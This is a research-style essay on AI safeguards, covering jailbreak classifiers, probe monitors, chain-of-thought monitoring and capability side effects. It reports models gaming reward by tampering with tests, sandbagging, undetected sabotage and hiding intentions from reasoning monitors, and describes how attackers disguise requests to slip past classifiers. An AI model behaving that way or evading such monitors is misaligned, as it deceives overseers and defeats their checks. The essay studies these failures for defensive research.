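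An improved version of the prototype used smaller classifiers, many more examples of harmless content and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's wider constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. Guarding more subjects is therefore likely to cause more false alarms.

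In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline.

Anthropic points out that the test favoured the attackers in two ways. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could patch them. But a week's work for a $20,000 prize is very little compared with what a government could spend.

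### A cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues began their 2026 work by attacking the earlier design, and found that people could break up or disguise harmful material so that neither classifier recognised it. The disguises also made the policy perform worse, because it had to work through them too. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get a much less competent assistant, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

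Their exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt, made disguises harder but needed 50% more computation. To save money, the researchers tried a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. In the final version, the cheap classifier is a probe on the policy's own activations. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines both verdicts:

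final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The probe and the language-model classifier worked better together than either did alone, apparently because their mistakes tended to overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers.

The researchers counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

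| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, retested | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is by far the clearest improvement. Refusals improved less than the rates of 0.38% in 2025 and 0.05% in 2026 suggest, because the retested version of the earlier design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more often than the two before it.

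The evidence that robustness improved rests on very few successful attacks. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is encouraging. But nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-stage cascade either, and experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

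Within about a year, Anthropic had made this kind of protection cheap enough to run on all its traffic and hard enough to break that an attacker needs skill and patience. The tests covered a few well-defined subjects and human attackers trying to get information from a chatbot. Neither set of tests included an agent that hides its own misconduct in the middle of ordinary work, which poses a different problem for a monitor.

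### What broke the probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise from the prompt when a user is asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. They chose this subject partly because such requests are easy to confuse with legitimate security work.

The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on material that differed from the training data in various ways. The long test prompts, for example, contained a harmful request within up to a million tokens of ordinary code. For comparison, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge each prompt.

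| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long prompts | Missed: gradual conversations | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: newly disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Selected new probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
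| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because averaging over so many tokens diluted the attack's signal. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it also failed on prompts of a million tokens. The new probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score. It needed no long prompts in training. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but training then took 22 times as many resources.

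A better probe design helped much less with gradual conversations, which begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The new probe missed about a quarter of these, even though its training data included similar conversations. It also missed 42% of the requests that another model had disguised with only one try at each. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite researchers who argue that doing so may be impossible.

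Some probes avoided misses by flagging nearly everything. One variant caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash handled gradual conversations and disguised requests better than the selected probe, but running a language model on every prompt takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a cascade too, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates is large. Any such cascade is still vulnerable if an attacker finds a prompt that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because that prompt never reaches the language model.

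Defenders may be able to improve their monitors faster by using AI. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It closed roughly half the gap between the performance of the attention probe it started from and the estimated best a probe could reach. The same system also improved the prompt that generated disguised attacks, so attackers can gain from such automation too.

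### Rare harm and common false alarms

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 105 for each harmful one it catches.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

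harmless requests flagged per harmful one caught = *f* × (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *m*) × *p*)

A monitor that missed nothing would still flag 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, while halving the false-alarm rate would reduce that number to about 53. At the selected Gemini probe's false-alarm rate of 0.7%, there would be about 737 harmless flags for each harmful one. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with this kind of arithmetic in mind, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

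Whether 105 is too many depends on what the system does after a flag. If it only declines to answer, about a hundred people are briefly annoyed for every harmful request it stops, which seems acceptable for keeping someone from making a nerve agent. The same ratio would be terrible if the system closed accounts or called the police. In a cascade, a flag only triggers a closer check by a monitor that uses more compute, which is why Cunningham and colleagues can tolerate a first stage that flags 5.5% of everything.

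Looking at a user's whole record also helps. With the same error rates, someone who makes 100 harmful requests sets off the monitor about 95 times, while someone who makes 100 harmless ones usually doesn't set it off at all. But false alarms aren't spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher could build up a suspicious record without doing anything wrong.

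As agents improve and take on longer tasks, their monitors need lower false-alarm rates to avoid interrupting more of those tasks. If a monitor checks every action and wrongly stops 0.1% of them, a 500-action task has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful interruption. Keeping that chance near 5% requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, or 0.001% for a task of 5,000 actions. These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer tasks would be interrupted, but longer tasks would still require a more accurate monitor. Raising the threshold for stopping an action would reduce interruptions but let more harmful actions through.

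### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing power

Attackers and defenders can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, measured how much each side gains from it. They worked mainly with classifiers, so their results are directly relevant to monitors.

The researchers turned language models of many sizes, from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for six tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, or which of two answers was less harmful. Some tasks were deliberately mechanical, such as checking whether two passwords matched. The attacker added a short string of tokens to a text that the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model then misclassified it. A seventh task tested whether chat models would still refuse harmful requests.

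Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's earlier account of the project, reports that chance differences in training sometimes mattered more than a doubling or even a tenfold increase in model size. This is probably because training can produce many solutions that classify ordinary texts equally well, and only some of them resist attack.

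Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, the researchers added 200 newly altered texts to the training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation, because each round required more.

The protection carried over to some unfamiliar attacks. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one, and large models mostly stayed robust when the attacker moved the added string slightly. No model of any size was reliably protected when the string appeared somewhere quite different in the text.

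To compare the two sides, the researchers asked how much computation *A* an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after the defender has spent an amount *D* on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results roughly follow a straight line, which means that

*A* = *c* × *D*ˢ

If the exponent *s* is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute the attacker needs. Howe and colleagues found an exponent below 1 for every model size, so attacks succeed more often when both sides double their compute. If *s* were 0.5, for instance, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs.

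However, larger models moved the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues think that, if this continues, a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. The exponent also doesn't show which side needs more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this study had to work out a new string for each text. The strongest attack also used the model's weights, which an outsider attacking a company's private monitor wouldn't have. These differences help the defender, but real attackers aren't limited to adding a few tokens, and a universal jailbreak saves them from having to start again each time.

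The study tested adversarial training by itself, whereas companies combine several safeguards. Its results give no reason to think that monitors will become robust simply by using larger models, and developers will have to keep spending money on adversarial training.

### Reading the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Many developers also monitor agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. An agent that plans to falsify a test result may reveal the plan there. Unlike an output classifier, this kind of monitor relies on the policy to write down evidence of its plans.

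OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, states that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

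Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so it is evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage from the company's system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*. The system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol.

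OpenAI reports that the policy itself became more robust over the same period. Astra resists jailbreaks and injected instructions better than Sol does, and it stays within its permissions more reliably. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That last result is hard to interpret alongside the others. Suppose the monitor flagged 80 of Sol's 100 cases of misbehaviour, and flagged Astra 40 times. Astra may have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or 100 times, with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, so the first explanation may well be closer. But if a monitor depends on what the model writes, and the model now writes less that is incriminating, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be.

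Astra's design may make this worse. The model uses a looped transformer, which runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing it down. Forkast blames this design for Astra's less legible reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

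OpenAI now runs monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. This takes significant computing power, but OpenAI describes the model's alignment as its main protection. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Probes are an obvious candidate, since a policy may have less control over its activations than over its words. However, the Gemini probes were used to detect harmful requests from users, and detecting a policy that conceals its own aims is harder.

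## Whether robustness work on safeguards also makes agents more capable

The repeated adversarial training that keeps a monitor ahead of its attackers may also make agents more capable, which would weaken the case for doing it. Alex Ray, a machine learning researcher, thinks adversarial training primarily boosts capabilities. Developers notice that their model makes some predictable error and train it until it no longer does. If a complaints agent keeps mistaking sarcastic complaints for praise, training it on a few thousand sarcastic complaints will teach it to understand customers better. An agent whose goal is to close complaints without answering them can use that understanding too.

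Ray also suspects that adversarial training removes some weaknesses and adds others, since a model that resists one kind of attack is often vulnerable to another. He calls this a wild conjecture and says measurements could change his mind. If he is right, developers get less robustness from the training than they think, which makes any gain in capability harder to justify.

His argument is about training the model that acts. Hardening a separate classifier changes the classifier's weights but not the agent's, so any capability gain has to reach the agent in some other way. But the argument applies directly to safeguards inside the policy, such as refusals and resistance to injected instructions.

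### What robustness training does to ordinary performance

A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that safety research produces as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside assess it separately from how much general progress in AI helps with a safety problem. A few of their assessments are relevant to the choice between safeguards and goals.

| Research area | Does general progress help with it? | Does it make models more capable? |
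|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Barely | Not for images, but difficult text that people write seems to |
| Anomaly detection | Somewhat | Mostly not, because most detectors work on a fixed model |
| Honesty | There is little evidence that it does | Researchers can avoid this, though lie detectors might uncover hidden knowledge |
| Aversion to gaining power | Progress probably makes the problem worse | No, it restricts what a model can do |

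Ray's claim is close to the opposite of what happens with image classifiers. Nearly all the methods for making them robust fail to improve ordinary accuracy, and adversarial training lowers it dramatically. Training a language model on program-generated text attacks also adds little to its general ability. Training on human-written examples does seem to improve it, perhaps because people trying to fool a model often end up writing hard questions. Ray's claim fits the sarcastic complaints well for the same reason.

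Work on honesty and aversion to power targets the agent's goals, and on these ratings it has about as few side effects on capabilities as work on detectors. A researcher whose only concern is to avoid speeding up AI therefore has little reason to prefer working on monitors to working on goals. However, the ratings are Hendrycks and Woodside's own judgements from 2022, when language models were much weaker.

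A defence that lowers accuracy won't make an agent more dangerous, but companies won't want to use it. Gleave and McLean cite work that recovered some of the lost accuracy by adapting how strongly training alters each example. They expect the research they recommend to have limited externalities, but they admit that one of the easiest ways to make a model more robust may be to make it generally more capable. Pre-training, for example, makes image classifiers more robust. Many weaknesses that attackers exploit also look like incompetence, such as the Go program KataGo's difficulty with positions that require careful counting.

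They therefore advise safety researchers to try to narrow the gap between average and worst-case performance, rather than just raise the worst case. Suppose a classifier gets 85% of ordinary texts right and 40% of texts that an attacker has altered. One team trains a larger model that scores 90% and 45%. Another team finds a defence that keeps ordinary accuracy at 85% and raises accuracy on altered texts to 45%. Both teams improve the worst case by 5 points, but only the second narrows the gap, from 45 points to 40, which a larger model would not have done anyway. A team could also narrow the gap by making the classifier worse at ordinary texts, so researchers need to report both scores as well as the difference.

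### The Safetywashing test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, tried to settle such questions in *Safetywashing* by measuring which safety benchmarks a company could improve on just by training a more capable model. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and the variance was 1. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. If *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and *w*₁ to *w*₁₂ are the weights, then

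capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

If there were only two tests and scores on them tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score about 1.4. In the real data, this single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

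For each safety benchmark, the researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on the benchmark with their order on the capabilities score. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. If their safety ranks are instead 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 30%.

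Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The researchers also compared safety results with the amount of computation used to train each language model. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

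| Robustness benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions about text, which people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, rewording and distractions | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with stronger changes to the words | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
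| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that an automatic search found | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% | Not measured |
| PGD | Photographs with small calculated changes | −41.8% | Not measured |

"Adversarial robustness" evidently covers at least two different properties. ANLI and ImageNet-A mostly test models on difficult material, which more capable models handle better. This agrees with Hendrycks and Woodside's impression that difficult text written by people raises capability. The alterations in AdvGLUE made little difference to the ranking, since its unaltered tasks already had a 61.7% correlation with capability.

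More capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and may have been slightly worse. With 26 independent models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 39% in either direction one time in twenty, so two of the three negative correlations could easily be noise. The PGD result comes from 63 adversarially trained image classifiers. Those with better ordinary accuracy tended to be easier to attack, which suggests a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

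Ren and colleagues criticize arguments that nobody has tested. Their list of "dubious intuitive arguments" includes the distinction between ordinary misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization, along with its usual conclusion that safety requires robust alignment as well as robust capabilities. They treat Gleave and McLean's distinction between average and worst cases the same way. They argue that someone has to check whether each distinction affects the results, but they don't claim that either is false.

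*Safetywashing* tests the alignment argument only weakly. It uses two benchmarks of how much people, or a language model standing in for them, like a chatbot's answers, and finds correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. But people like competent answers, so these benchmarks can't separate a model's goals from its competence. The CoinRun experiment could, because the agents kept their skill after the coin was moved but ran past it. Two other benchmarks in *Safetywashing* come closer to testing goals. More capable models tended to flatter more and behave worse in text adventure games, with correlations of −66.8% between capability and avoiding flattery and −49.9% between capability and good conduct. Both results fit Mikulik's picture of two axes that can move independently.

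### What the correlation leaves open

The correlations also depend on which models the researchers chose. More capable models tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, so a high correlation might reflect that training rather than capability. A company could lower a benchmark's correlation by adding several less capable models with strong defences to the sample. Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating the figures whenever new training methods are adopted, and they intend the results mainly as a guide to which problems will remain as models grow.

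A more serious limitation is that the correlation shows whether more capable models are more robust, whereas Ray thinks that robustness training makes a model more capable. If such training added two points to every model's mathematics score, the models' ranking and the correlation would both stay the same.

To test Ray's claim, researchers have to train copies of one model with and without the defence and compare their general ability. Image classifiers' drop in accuracy is evidence of this kind, as are the tests by Chen and colleagues, whose fixes for jailbreaks and other failures made the models worse at following exact instructions. Ray's claim therefore seems too broad. It probably holds when developers train an agent on hard cases from its own job, but it looks wrong for most defences against deliberate manipulation.

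### Results from newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. Across 21 models, capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (rank correlation +0.08). More capable models tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (+0.60) but worse at avoiding misconduct in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail people or leak information (−0.44).

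Correlations across a small number of models can be badly misleading. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. When they had eighteen models, the correlation was +0.02. The correlations in *Safetywashing* come from only slightly more than eighteen models, so their exact size isn't very reliable.

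An agent can also score as safe because it is incompetent. One of the benchmarks gives an agent a harmful task with several steps and records how much of it the agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B had the safest result, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest science score of the eighteen models. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends reading safety results alongside capability scores because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

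Two tests of leading companies' models support the same conclusion as the jailbreak figure. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to injected instructions among 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable and the easiest to attack. In a large August test of known jailbreaks, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to many that worked on nearly any request. All four were flagship models, so their developers' work on jailbreaks probably mattered more than general ability.

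These results suggest that companies can't rely on general progress to make safeguards robust. They don't rule out that hardening a safeguard also makes an agent more capable, through the models, training signals or release decisions the two share.

### Shared models, data and methods

Improving a probe is the clearest example of safeguard work that doesn't make the agent more capable, because a probe changes nothing in the policy. Hendrycks and Woodside make the same point about anomaly detectors, most of which work on fixed models.

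A monitor that is itself a language model is more closely tied to the agent, because both start from the same kind of pre-trained model. For the Gemini tests, Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. In one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, models judge whether each of 571 records of what agents did is unsafe. More capable models did better overall. Their general knowledge had a correlation of +0.71 with the average of their accuracy on unsafe and harmless records, but only +0.16 with their accuracy on harmless records alone. General capability therefore seems to help a monitor catch more misconduct but not to reduce false alarms much.

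The benchmark's headline score hides this. It is a measure called F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction *p* of the records is unsafe, a monitor that calls everything unsafe gets

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Here *p* is 0.527, which gives 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. A company that chose a judge by this score might pay for a more capable model and get one that raises more alarms.

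Work on agent capabilities generally improves monitors more than work on monitors improves agent capabilities. A company that wants a better monitor can use the latest model it trained for its agents, and fine-tuning a copy as a classifier does not change the agent. Developers could also train the policy on the examples they collect for a classifier, but jailbreak examples mostly teach it to refuse.

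A monitor that detects poor work can improve an agent's performance more broadly. Suppose an agent repairs software faults and succeeds 70% of the time. A checker catches 90% of the failed repairs and approves all the good ones, and the agent gets one more try whenever the checker rejects its work. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 89%, without any change to the agent's weights. A chemical weapons classifier doesn't have a comparable effect, because blocking a forbidden answer doesn't help anyone finish a legitimate task. Developers can therefore limit this side effect by building monitors for specific harms and by stopping or reporting a flagged agent instead of letting it try again.

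Safeguard research could also make agents more capable by giving developers ideas for better models. In the discussion under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, an interview from January 2023, one commenter expected research on models' inner workings to inspire better designs. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no leading model had become more accurate because of that research. Probes draw on the same kind of research, so the reply was reassuring about them at the time, but nobody has shown that it still holds.

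### Better reward models allow more training

If developers use the safeguard to train the agent, the separation disappears. Gao and colleagues, whose 2022 results Gleave and McLean cite, measured how answers change as developers optimise harder against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they selected answers more and more strictly by a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. It roughly followed

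true score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what that model would normally write. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the small model's errors reduce that gain. The true score reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) when *d* is α/(2β).

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. The best point is at *d* = 5, with a true score of 2.5. If developers harden the reward model and β falls to 0.05, the best point moves to *d* = 10 and the true score rises to 5. Halving the harm from errors therefore doubles both the useful amount of optimisation and the gain from it. For a coding agent, that gain is largely in competence at writing software.

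Improving the grader used in training is the clearest case in which work on safeguards also makes the agent more capable, but it affects the agent's goal too. Suppose a coding agent passes 60 of 100 tasks by solving them and another 20 by tampering with the tests. A weak grader rewards all 80, so the agent learns both to code and to tamper. A grader that detects tampering rewards only the 60, so the agent can then earn more reward only by getting better at the work. It becomes more capable and has less reason to acquire the goal of satisfying the grader. Companies want such graders for commercial reasons anyway, and if Greenblatt is right that continuing human feedback corrects most errors, a safety team's extra contribution to capability may be small.

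The trade is worse when the grader reads the policy's reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained agents on coding tasks with a reward that included a monitor of their chain of thought. A small amount of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with more training they learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning and continued to cheat. Developers would then have a more capable agent and a monitor that no longer alerted them to its cheating. The evasion that Wong and colleagues observed in 2026 suggests that this danger also applies to other kinds of monitors.

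Developers can prevent this by keeping the monitor out of training, as DeepMind recommends to preserve an independent check, but they then give up any gains from using the monitor as a grader. A company under pressure to produce a better coding agent will be tempted to use every accurate detector as a source of reward.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

A safeguard can lead people to use an agent's abilities more widely without changing those abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Depending on the safeguards, the same abilities can be suitable for one group of customers and too dangerous for another. Lower costs and fewer false alarms also widen use, because they made Anthropic's classifiers practical for a real product.

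Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive expects companies to slow their releases until their controls catch up with their models. Altman suspects that progress on alignment and safety will set the pace from now on. If he is right, finishing a reliable monitor three months early also moves the next model's public release forward by three months.

Researchers had argued about this side effect in the 2023 discussion of Altman's interview. One commenter pointed out that unreliability keeps AI out of many products, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice will make products more valuable. The commenter still thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work with such effects, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety for the sake of small delays in AI progress. The commenter roughly estimated that if a tenth of the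 field worked on safety without worrying about side effects, overall progress would speed up by less than 1%.

The opposing commenter wanted researchers to follow a rule of minimizing externalities, because people would find a rule harder to bend than a case-by-case judgement. Competition and motivated reasoning make it easy to believe that a gain in capability will later improve safety enough to justify it. The commenter's example was an OpenAI alignment team whose work on instruction following had helped ChatGPT arrive much earlier. But the rule covered only general abilities such as reasoning and planning, so under it a monitor that makes a product safe enough to sell has no externality, even though it may lead to the agent running on millions of computers.

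The estimate of less than 1% is less reassuring if Altman is right. It was based on safety research being a small contribution to a field that was advancing anyway. If inadequate safeguards are the only thing delaying a finished model, a modest improvement in them can lead to an earlier release. The public then gets a stronger agent sooner, but the agent is better monitored than it would have been if the company had lost patience and released it without the improvement.

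How often companies wait for robust safeguards before releasing a model is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were available to the public even though many universal jailbreaks worked on them, so robust safeguards were evidently not a condition of their release. If a company would release its model anyway, making the safeguards more robust reduces harm without making the release earlier. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a model from acting, since most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were instances of an internal research model.

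## Whether a monitor can be robust and still enforce the wrong standard

A company that holds back an agent until its monitor is reliable also has to decide what the monitor should detect, and it can get this wrong. Even a simple probe with no goals gives higher scores to some feature, and its developers can't be sure that this feature is the harm they had in mind. A classifier can therefore fail in the same two ways as the delivery robot. It may miss its feature in unfamiliar material, or detect the feature accurately everywhere even though the feature isn't the harm.

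### A detector that learned the tone of an answer

Suppose a company trains a lie detector for its complaints agent on 1,000 answers. All the honest answers give bad news ("Unfortunately, nobody has sent your refund") and all the lies are cheerful ("Good news, your refund is on its way"). A detector that flags cheerful answers as lies would classify all 1,000 correctly.

In use, tone matches honesty less closely. Out of 100 lies, 90 are cheerful and 10 are gloomy, such as a claim that the bank has delayed a refund when nobody sent one. Out of 100 honest answers, 20 are cheerful because the refund is on its way. The detector flags cheerful answers, so it catches 90 lies and also flags 20 honest answers. If the agent starts writing in slang and the detector recognises cheerful slang only half the time, it catches 45 lies and flags 10 honest answers.

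The developers then rewrite the 1,000 examples in slang and train on those too. The detector again catches 90 lies, so it has become more robust to disguise. But it also raises 20 false alarms again, and it still misses the 10 gloomy lies. Adding versions in verse or Russian would not help with either problem, because every rewritten example keeps the tone of the original. The developers need training examples of cheerful truths and gloomy lies, just as the CoinRun agents needed levels with the coin somewhere else.

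The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* had a milder version of this fault, because it responded mostly but not only to whether an answer was true. When an answer falsely claimed that auditors had verified a company's environmental record, the detector put the probability of a lie above 99.9%, whether the claim was in casual English, Russian or verse. But the probability fell to 7% when Cundy and Gleave wrote the claim with words common in the truthful examples, such as "unfortunately" and "avoidance", which a test using only translations and poems would have missed.

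### What deception probes detect

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The system prompt told the model either to answer honestly or to give false answers. Kumar scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random deceptive answer as more deceptive than a random honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

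On ordinary answers, every model's best probe scored at least 0.998. Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk and sarcasm, and the average for the largest model fell to 0.485. In a second experiment, training on four of the styles brought the score to 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had made the probes fragile. For the largest model, though, the choice of layer seems to have mattered more. The second experiment read activations from a different layer, where a probe with no training on styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four.

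The robust probe may not be detecting lies. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The original probe for the largest model scored 1.000 on the successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers. It was apparently detecting that the model had been told to lie, and training on more styles may only have made it better at that. Kumar suggests that such a probe could still warn of bad intent. But a model that lies for its own reasons has no such instruction in its prompt, and the experiments did not include such a model.

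The probes also did badly when the kind of deception changed. For the largest model, a probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on a test where deceptive answers contradicted what the model seemed to believe. A score so far below 0.5 means the probe usually gave a higher deception score to the honest answer than to the deceptive one.

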